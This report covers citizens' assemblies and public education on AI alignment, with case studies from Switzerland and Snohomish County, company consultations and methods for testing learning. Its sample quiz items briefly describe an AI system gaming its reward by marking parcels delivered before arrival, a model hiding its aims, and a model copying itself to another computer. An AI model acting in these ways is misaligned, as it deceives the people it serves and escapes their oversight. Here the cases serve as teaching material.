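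Organisers of an assembly on alignment should include attitude to AI among the traits they balance. People who are very worried or very enthusiastic about AI are more likely to give up several weekends, and balancing age and education will not correct this. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK similarly balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change. Pay and childcare also help, because without them most volunteers will be people with free time.

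An assembly can offer recommendations that people with different views have worked out together, along with the members' reasons. Its votes are not a poll of the public, even if its membership is well balanced. For 40 people, the formula gives a margin of error of 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 doesn't show that most of the public would agree.

Organisers should be clear about which kind of assembly they are running. In spring 2026, 99 people took part in a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on data and AI in Edinburgh. Participants in such events have an interest in the subject and can contribute expertise, but they don't mirror the population. The report on the Edinburgh event called for a citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

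#### Evidence and witnesses

The written evidence can label each point as established, disputed or a question of values, and two specialists with opposing views should check it. If the evidence isn't ready, the organiser should postpone the meetings to avoid repeating "GM Nation?", where the debate went ahead without the main official evidence.

Organizers should choose witnesses differently for settled and disputed points. One clear teacher is enough to explain how developers train a model, because giving two opponents equal time would suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. On disputed points, each side should choose its own witness. An assembly on alignment needs at least one witness who thinks loss of control is likely, one who thinks the idea is far-fetched, and one who thinks the subject distracts from present harms. A frontier developer can send a witness but should not help to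 choose the others. Members should be able to call their own witnesses after the first day, when they know what they are missing.

#### Discussion and voting

Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, where a trained facilitator makes sure that quiet members speak. Software companies now offer AI tools for this work. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that strengthen people's own abilities from tools that take over the task. Live translation is of the first kind, because it lets members talk to people they could not otherwise understand. But when staff present a language model's summary of a discussion to the group as "what you said", practitioners describe the summary as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. A debate on alignment calls for further caution because the model's developer may have a stake in the outcome.

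A high threshold in the final vote, such as 80 percent, keeps out recommendations that barely half the members support, but it also favours vague ones that nobody minds. Publishing the count for every proposal, including the rejected ones, shows where members disagreed, and a short minority statement can explain why.

### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organised an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such processes, designed and led it. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly in enough detail to compare it with the eight steps.

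#### Recruitment

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The organisers sent each one an invitation to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and 734 people did. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, about 2.5 percent of those invited. The organisers then drew 40 members at random from this group, weighting each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the assembly closer to the population in age, sex, education and political position.

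The weighting reduced the number of graduates in the group. Among the volunteers, 49.2 percent had a degree, so a simple draw would have produced about 20 graduates, but the final group had 15. People on the political right made up a smaller share of the volunteers than of all respondents, and the draw only partly corrected this. When the questionnaire asked how people felt about AI, 37 percent were positive, 30 percent neutral and 31 percent negative. The organisers could have used these answers to balance the group, but the report does not list attitude to AI among the criteria.

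#### Timetable

| Day | What the members did | What they had at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Agreed rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI, and talked with two members of the national parliament | Messages for the report's preamble |
| 2 November | Questioned experts and formulated issues in workshops | Eight clusters of issues |
| 15 November | Merged and selected issues, then split into five groups | Five issues with objectives |
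| 16 November | Drafted proposals, debated them together and voted | 20 proposals, by the organisers' count |

The staff edited the final wording of the proposals on a large screen while the members watched, so nobody could quietly change it later. The two-week break gave members time to think and talk to their families. According to the preamble, the members deliberated without using AI.

#### How much concerned alignment

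The questionnaire suggested that alignment would come up. Sixty-three percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. This was the fourth-largest of six concerns, behind malicious use at 81 percent but ahead of job losses at 59 percent. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and about 40 percent appear to have chosen the prevention of uncontrolled or dangerous AI. (The report gives 21.3 percent of all *answers*. It puts data protection at 36.4 percent of answers and 68 percent of *people*, and the same ratio turns 21.3 into about 40.)

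Yet none of the proposals deals directly with an AI system that pursues something nobody intended. They cover a federal AI office, research funding, public education, retraining, a label for human-made work, copyright, data protection and cybercrime. The closest proposal calls for an independent body to check that AI meets ethical standards. The members come closer in the preamble, where, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

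One likely reason is the evidence members heard. The introductory talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects, but the report doesn't mention loss of control among its topics. The open-ended question also played a part, because members who have to choose five issues out of everything AI affects will naturally choose problems they know from their own lives. The assembly therefore doesn't show that Swiss citizens consider alignment unimportant, and an organiser who wants their judgement on alignment has to ask about it specifically.

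#### Independence and response

Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, spoke at the expert hearings on the second day, and is listed in the report as an organiser. The only other expert the report names is Olga Baranova of the association CH++. One of the proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient.

The members may well have reached this view by themselves. Before the assembly, 57 percent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. But a reader can't tell whether the members were influenced, and a witness from elsewhere would have removed the doubt. In the exit questionnaire, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is good evidence that nobody felt pushed, but weaker evidence that the information was complete, since members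 wouldn't notice the absence of an argument they had never heard. On average they also left with a more favourable view of AI, which could be because they learned more about it or because they heard mostly one perspective.

No public authority committed to responding to the assembly's proposals. The organisers planned to publicise them and look for ways to bring them into future debates. The assembly's recruitment and timetable were careful, but the lack of any obligation to do something with the proposals is its main weakness as a model for others.

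### A county with a narrower question

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, took nearly the opposite approach. Its council voted 3 to 1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly on how local government should use AI. Journalists had found that two nearby cities were using chatbots to write policy documents and replies to residents' emails. At least one city employee had told an AI tool to steer its answers about a software contract away from one company. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) gives this background and reports that the council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out and explain its decisions. An outside body was to evaluate the process.

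| | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|
| Question | AI in general | The county government's own use of AI |
| Members | 40 | 29 |
| Time | Four days | Three weekends, about 40 hours |
| Result | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations |
| Who should reply | Nobody in particular | The county council |
| Alignment | A passage in the preamble | Not part of the question |

*Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) reports that the organisers of the county's assembly planned for about 40 members, but 29 took part. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* still gives the number as 40, and reports more than 1,000 hours of collective work. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* puts the work at roughly 40 hours. At 40 hours each, 29 people would have worked 1,160 hours, so the lower number fits well.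 If the organisers did select 40 people, about a quarter dropped out, which can make a group less balanced.

The members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The council recognised their work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). A reasoned answer to each recommendation would be a better test of the council's commitment, since recognition takes little effort.

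Nate Nehring, one of the councillors behind the project, thought AI was a good subject because people were less polarised about it than about other issues. That may be true of chatbots in county offices, but it is less certain for a ban on superintelligence, which has become a subject of election campaigns.

### Deliberation across borders

A national assembly can advise its own government, but loss of control over AI in one country could harm people in every country. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, has proposed five designs for global deliberation on AI, which differ in who takes part and who is likely to listen.

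| Design | Likely strength | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports | There is a definite text to discuss, and somebody responsible for it | Others set the agenda |
| An independent global assembly | Members from many countries hear one another | It is expensive, and no government has to reply |
| Local dialogues around the world on shared questions | Many people can take part in their own language | Whoever combines the results has great influence over them |
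| Online collective intelligence, in which many people contribute and vote | It is fast and cheap per person | Participants select themselves and spend little time on evidence |
| AI questions added to deliberations on other subjects | The organisation already exists | AI gets little time, and alignment less |

For alignment, having a citizens' panel review scientific reports looks the most practical. The panel could read each new edition of the International AI Safety Report and say which of the disputed risks it would tolerate and under what conditions.

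Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and in September was designing a model for community assemblies. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global citizens' assembly was being set up in 2025, but with climate as its first subject.

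The most ambitious proposal concerns the pace of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay Landemore (2026) wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a "stag hunt". In this problem from game theory, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only for fear that the others will. In the AI race, the stag is a safe, shared pace and the hare is a temporary lead over rivals. Players in a stag hunt don't have to be forced to cooperate, but each needs assurance that the others will.

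Landemore and Tang argue that this assurance requires both verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators who work inside the companies could do the verification, but the companies choose them and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. To address this, Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly that is independent of companies and governments.

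The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a company or government would prefer a decisive lead to a shared slowdown even when it trusted its rivals, assurance would not stop it from racing. An assembly also can't inspect a data centre itself, so it would rely on the same evaluators for its facts. But it could add a public standard that no company had written.

### Public input run by AI companies

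AI companies have run some of the largest consultations on AI. Anthropic's 2023 experiment was the most directly about alignment. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles.

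Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a model trained with public input gave less biased outputs in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with participants from a single country.

The experiment also shows that people without technical training can say what an AI system should aim at, though they can't tell whether training has made the system pursue that aim. A constitution could fail for the same technical reasons however many people wrote it.

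The experiment had little effect on Claude. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 it had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. But according to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

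Other companies have similar records. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta held online "Community Forums" with Stanford University, including one in 2022 where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Later forums covered generative AI.

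In one of the later forums, representative samples from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa discussed AI agents, a topic quite close to alignment. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants had a positive outlook on agents but wanted control over their interactions with them. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if they couldn't see what the agents were doing. Participants also used AI tools more after the event. Stanford presents this as a sign that they wanted to learn, but increased use also benefits a company that offers such tools.

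Company consultations can reach many more people than an assembly, and a company can act on the results without waiting for a law. Against that, it chooses the question, holds the data and decides what to do. A survey of Claude users also leaves out everybody who avoids the product. Before taking part, a non-profit organisation or university could ask the company to meet four conditions:

- The company says in advance which decision the results will affect.
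- Somebody outside the company selects the participants and writes the evidence.
- Independent researchers can analyse the data.
- The company publishes the suggestions it rejected, with its reasons.

None of this gives the public a say in whether a company should build a system at all. Governments should be the ones to ask that question, because a company is unlikely to accept every answer.

### Objections

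#### It costs too much

An assembly costs far more per participant than "GM Nation?", which cost £500,000, according to New Statesman (2003), or about £25 for each person at its meetings. This is because an assembly has to recruit, house and often pay its members for several days. But an assembly's total cost is small next to the $21.3 million that the AI super PACs spent on one New York primary.

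A better reason not to spend the money is that nobody will use the result. An organiser with a small budget should cut the number of members before cutting their time or the quality of the evidence, because twenty-four people with four days and good witnesses can do more than a hundred people with one afternoon.

#### It is too slow

Snohomish County took almost a year to get from the council's vote to the final recommendations, a long time given how fast AI changes. In Cambridge, about six months passed between the board's appointment and the new law, and the moratorium stopped the riskier experiments for part of that time.

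How much this matters depends on the question. People's views on how much risk is acceptable change more slowly than the technology does, so a recommendation about them can outlast several generations of models. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests setting limits in advance so that officials can act within hours. A permanent committee, like the one Cambridge set up, can deal with new developments without starting again each time.

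Landemore proposes consulting the public in stages. AI companies' chatbots would first consult huge numbers of people within months and produce an interim draft of what AI should and shouldn't do. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions, and local, national and global assemblies could later replace it. Landemore acknowledges that the quick first stage has a weakness. When The Economist compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries, the models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's. Models that summarise public opinion could also make it more extreme. An interim draft can also become hard to change once governments and companies rely on it.

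#### Whoever controls the evidence controls the result

This is the most serious objection for alignment, because members can't observe the subject themselves and so depend heavily on witnesses. A balanced supervisory board helps but is not enough. "GM Nation?" had supporters, opponents and undecided people on its steering group, and the evidence still came too late.

The Swiss case suggests another safeguard. Shortly before the final vote, the organiser could give each side ten minutes to tell the members what they have not heard. Members could then ask about any important omission a witness names. Publishing all the evidence and the list of witnesses, with their employers and funders, lets outsiders check for omissions too.

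#### Governments ignore the results

Governments can often ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendations, since few assemblies have any legal power. In 2003 the British government pledged to take the public's views on genetically modified crops into account (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). After the government announced its policy on the crops, a Commons committee complained that it had not responded constructively to the committee's criticism (Farmers Weekly, *Committee slams GM decision*).

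A government that rejects a recommendation and explains why has not ignored it. An outsider can judge whether an assembly had any influence by looking up the official reply to each recommendation and checking a year later whether the authority did what it said. An organiser who can't get a written promise of such replies should consider spending the money on something else, or tell the volunteers before they commit their time that nobody has agreed to respond to their recommendations.

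## Checking whether people have learned anything

The members of the Swiss assembly left with a more favourable view of AI, and the audience of a Harvard talk on extinction risk left with a gloomier one. Neither change shows that anybody learned anything. People can also change their minds because, for example, the speaker is charming, the rest of the room seems to agree, or nobody has mentioned the main counterargument. And they can learn a lot without changing their opinion, for instance when the facts are roughly what they had assumed.

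In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read warnings about AI also changed some of their opinions. But the reading test only screened out careless readers, so it could not show whether better understanding had changed anyone's mind.

### Education and persuasion

An event educates people if they can afterwards answer more factual questions correctly and explain both sides better, and it persuades them if it changes their opinions. Many events do both. Campaigners have every right to persuade, but a library or ministry that has paid for education should check that people learned something.

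One way to judge a change of opinion is to compare it with the change that a balanced process produces. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes using deliberative polls in this way to assess how chatbots influence their users' views. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The same comparison would work for a public talk. If a deliberative poll raised people's estimate of a risk by 2 points and a talk raised it by 12, the talk's organiser should ask what it left out. The comparison depends on how balanced the reading is, which somebody still has to judge.

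### Four better outcomes

The easiest way to check is to ask people how much they have learned, but their answers are a poor guide. According to *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), evaluators usually assess AI courses for teachers as the course ends, and almost always rely on what the teachers report about themselves. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores, and found a correlation of 0.055, close to zero, with a plausible range of about −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies come from one research programme, so the true figure may differ elsewhere. For the 288 teachers studied by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Verí reports correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between the parts of their self-ratings and the parts of their tests. All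 of these correlations are well below the one Fonseca and colleagues found for science in general.

Self-ratings can also rise without any teaching. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested interactive simulations about AI against two comparison groups. Users of the simulation on language models rated their AI literacy at 3.56 before and 3.77 after, but ratings on that topic also rose in one comparison group.

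The following outcomes are harder to measure but tell an organiser more:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Questions with right answers, before and after | The questions are out of date, or the course never covered them |
| Ability to state the opposing case | Opponents judge a short written argument | The judges recognise the writer's style |
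| Confidence that matches accuracy | People say how sure they are of each answer | Bad luck on the test looks like overconfidence |
| Retention | A second test some weeks later | The people who return are the keenest |

To test the second outcome, each participant writes five sentences in favour of the view they reject. The organiser puts each text beside one by somebody who holds that view, and asks other people who hold it to pick out the imitation. Judges would be right half the time by guessing, so if they spot a participant's text no more often than that, the participant has understood the opposing case. The economist Bryan Caplan called this an "ideological Turing test".

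Questions about confidence should be paired with factual questions. Suppose participants are on average 80 percent sure of their answers before a course and get 60 percent right, and afterwards they are 85 percent sure and get 80 percent right. Their confidence has risen, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If accuracy had stayed at 60 percent, the course would have made them more confident without making them more accurate.

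PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, asks people to judge how well they did on a test they have just taken. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses the Canadian answers to study overconfidence, but does not simply subtract the real score from the estimated one. With that method, anyone who scores badly through bad luck will look overconfident. An organiser can avoid this problem by comparing whole groups chosen at random, since luck will affect them about equally.

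### Three sample questions

Ready-made tests of AI knowledge exist, but they don't cover alignment. Verí describes AICOS-S, which has 12 questions and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. It covers six subjects, among them the ethics of AI and how generative AI works. An organiser would have to add questions such as these, which are untried:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers on offer |
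|---|---|---|
| A company rewards a delivery system for every parcel marked "delivered". Which event would show the system scoring well without doing what the company wanted? | It marks parcels as delivered before they arrive | A thief uses it to find empty houses. It misreads a smudged address. A power cut stops it |
| A model has passed 500 safety tests. What do the results show? | It behaved acceptably in those 500 tests | It will behave acceptably everywhere. It was hiding its real aims. Its developers can now read its aims |
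| Which of these questions could an experiment help to answer? | Can this model copy itself to another computer? | How much risk is faster medical research worth? How long should people wait for a useful product? What do we owe to people not yet born? |

The second question has one wrong answer that will tempt people who trust AI and another that will tempt people who fear it, so nobody can score well by following their general attitude. Before using the questions, the organiser should have them answered by one specialist who is worried about AI and one who isn't, and drop any they disagree on.

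Old questions also need checking. For a US Navy training programme, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, borrowed 30 questions from an established test and later dropped 17 that they considered obscure, outdated or off topic. One of these assumed that people could identify an AI system by making ironic remarks, but newer systems understand irony quite well. The researchers also excluded three questions from their analysis because the answer marked as correct turned out to be debatable.

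### The Harvard talk of March 2026

The best-documented test of a public event on extinction risk measured none of the four outcomes. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

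*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of the event's audience. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

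| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The largest rise, 0.80, was among people who had known only a little.

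The event very probably caused the change. Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so other news is an unlikely explanation. Chance is also unlikely. Kestin and Soares calculate that 29 upward moves out of 35 are 3,734 times more probable at the observed rate than if upward and downward moves were equally likely. But that ratio would be just as high whether people moved because they learned something, heard a one-sided case, or wanted to please the speaker.

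#### Who came and who answered

People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are not typical. Before the talk, their median answer was already in the 40 to 60 percent range, while AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent. Also before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Attitudes may have changed since those polls, but gaps this large suggest the audience was unusual.

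Half of the audience is missing from the main result. Forty people answered only the first survey, 24 answered only the second, and about 27 answered neither. The 29 people who moved upward are 33 percent of the matched participants. If no one else moved, they would be only 16 percent of the roughly 180 attendees, and the mean change would fall from 6.4 points to about 3. If everyone else moved upward, the share who did so would be 67 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone are not enough to narrow the range. People who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey, or may have left before it.

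#### What the comparison lacks

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room full of people who have just heard a warning. This matters less over a single hour than it would over several weeks. The lack of an opposing speaker matters more. Newcomers changed their estimates most, which could be because the arguments were strong and new to them, or because newcomers tend to follow the first confident speaker they hear. A sceptic speaking on another evening might have lowered their estimates by 12 points. Kestin's objections made the event fairer than a plain lecture, but a moderator who raises an objection is usually a weaker opponent than someone who believes it.

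Another weakness of the link with familiarity is that the survey asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone whose estimate has just jumped may conclude that they had known very little. Asking before the talk would have been just as easy and would have avoided this problem.

Both researchers were on stage, and Soares, who was also presenting his own book, has an interest in showing that such talks work. But they reported that some experts' views shifted in the opposite direction, and they list most of these limits themselves, including the self-selected audience and possible social pressure, so there is little reason to doubt the figures.

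Their interpretation is less secure. They suggest that people who changed their estimates and became more confident had gained "greater clarity". A persuasive but incomplete case would also make a listener feel clearer. The survey had no factual questions, so nobody can tell whether accuracy rose along with confidence.

### Evaluations that did measure knowledge

In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab tested factual knowledge at a Meta-sponsored forum on AI chatbots. It asked 1,545 people in four countries the same five questions before and after a weekend of discussion (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

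| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one way of using chatbots? | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| What are some of the challenges of using them? | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How do chatbots work? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What does "hallucination" mean? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data do language models train on? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

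Averaged over the five questions, correct answers rose by 11 points in Germany, between 9 and 10 in Spain and the United States, and about 4 in Brazil. These gains are real but modest, given that the briefing materials contained every answer. After the weekend, only 37 percent of the American participants could identify an accurate description of how chatbots work. "Don't know" answers fell as correct ones rose, so people seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more than they corrected mistakes.

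The forum had a control group of 1,108 people, who answered both surveys without taking part. Chang and colleagues used this group to check changes of opinion but reported knowledge scores only for participants, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions a second time. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 points depending on the country. Meta might welcome that result, but neither it nor the rise in worry at Harvard is evidence of learning.

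Norwegian researchers held deliberative polls in 2022 on the government's use of AI. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants gained knowledge and became more supportive. Support for three uses of AI, such as decisions on parole, rose by about 0.9 points more than in the comparison group on a seven-point scale. But the survey questions, published in the supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), asked people to rate their own knowledge of the subject. The study is therefore good evidence that attitudes changed but weak evidence that people learned anything. Reports on other deliberations cover only opinions. For example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes what 503 people in the United States and India wanted from AI agents after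 a forum in November 2025, but not what they had learned about them.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a French study of a two-hour school workshop, measured how 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. Some of the suggested prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop two days earlier accepted 51.5 percent of these prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for pupils who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the other pupils. The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved.

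This is stronger evidence than a self-rating, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random. Roughly a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) missed the test. If they were less interested in school than the rest, the workshop will look more effective than it was.

A test can also miss what people have learned. Bogart and colleagues found that sailors improved on practical tasks but not on a general test of AI literacy. Only 13 people took part in each of two courses, so the general test could easily have missed a moderate gain. Still, an organiser should test what the course taught, because a good course on alignment might not improve scores on a test of programming terms.

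*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports students' confidence before and after a university course, but states that the figures are not causal evidence that the teaching worked because there was no control group. None of these evaluations asked about alignment.

### A better trial

A trial of a public talk on alignment could recruit people for "an evening on science and technology", so that those already worried about AI would not be the main volunteers. After everyone had answered a first survey, the organiser would draw lots to put each person in one of three groups:

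- one hears a speaker who thinks loss of control is likely
- one hears a speaker who thinks the idea is far-fetched
- one hears a talk of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as astronomy

Everyone would take the same test that evening and again six weeks later. The test would cover the first three outcomes in the table above and, separately, each person's estimate of the risk. Somebody with no stake in either side should run the trial and publish the questions and the main comparison beforehand.

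#### How many people it needs

The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much people's scores vary. Suppose the organiser wants to detect a difference of 6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, about the size of the change at Harvard, and that scores have a standard deviation of 25, which is an assumption. With the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number per group is

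*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 6² ≈ 272

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Each group therefore needs about 280 people, with a small margin.

Using the answers from the first survey can roughly halve the number of people needed. Much of the variation in later answers comes from differences between people that existed before the talk, and the organiser can subtract the part that the earlier answers predict. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which reduces it to about 140 per group.

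With three groups of 140, 420 people have to return after six weeks. If three in ten do not, the organiser has to start with 200 per group, or 600 in all. That is large but not unrealistic. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment in Finland in spring 2026 in which about 400 students deliberated on AI in universities. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on a deliberation in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and a national control group of 273.

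If the organiser treats all three comparisons between the groups as equally important, they need a stricter test to avoid false alarms, and the number of people needed per group rises from 140 to about 186. Assigning whole school classes by lot raises the number far more, because classmates share a teacher and influence one another. With 25 pupils in a class and a modest correlation of 0.1 between classmates, the original 140 is multiplied by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, which gives about 476 pupils per group. People in the same hall also influence one another, so several small sessions, with more than one speaker for each side, are better than one large one.

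#### How to read the results

| Factual scores, compared with the astronomy group | Estimates of the risk | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher after both talks | Little change | People learned without being won over |
| Higher after both talks | Each group moved towards its speaker | Both talks taught and persuaded |
| Higher after both talks | Both groups moved the same way | Facts that both speakers gave may have changed minds |
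| No higher after either talk | Each group moved towards its speaker | Persuasion without measurable learning |
| Higher that evening, but not six weeks later | Any | People learned something and forgot it |

The organiser should report how many people in each group did not return, and repeat the calculation assuming that those people learned nothing. If the result still holds, missing answers probably don't explain it.

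A library with 60 people signed up for a course can run a simpler trial by drawing lots for 30 to attend in March and 30 in May, then testing everybody in April. Everyone who signed up still gets to attend. Under the same assumptions, a trial this small would reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more, but a course that lasts several weeks should produce one that large.
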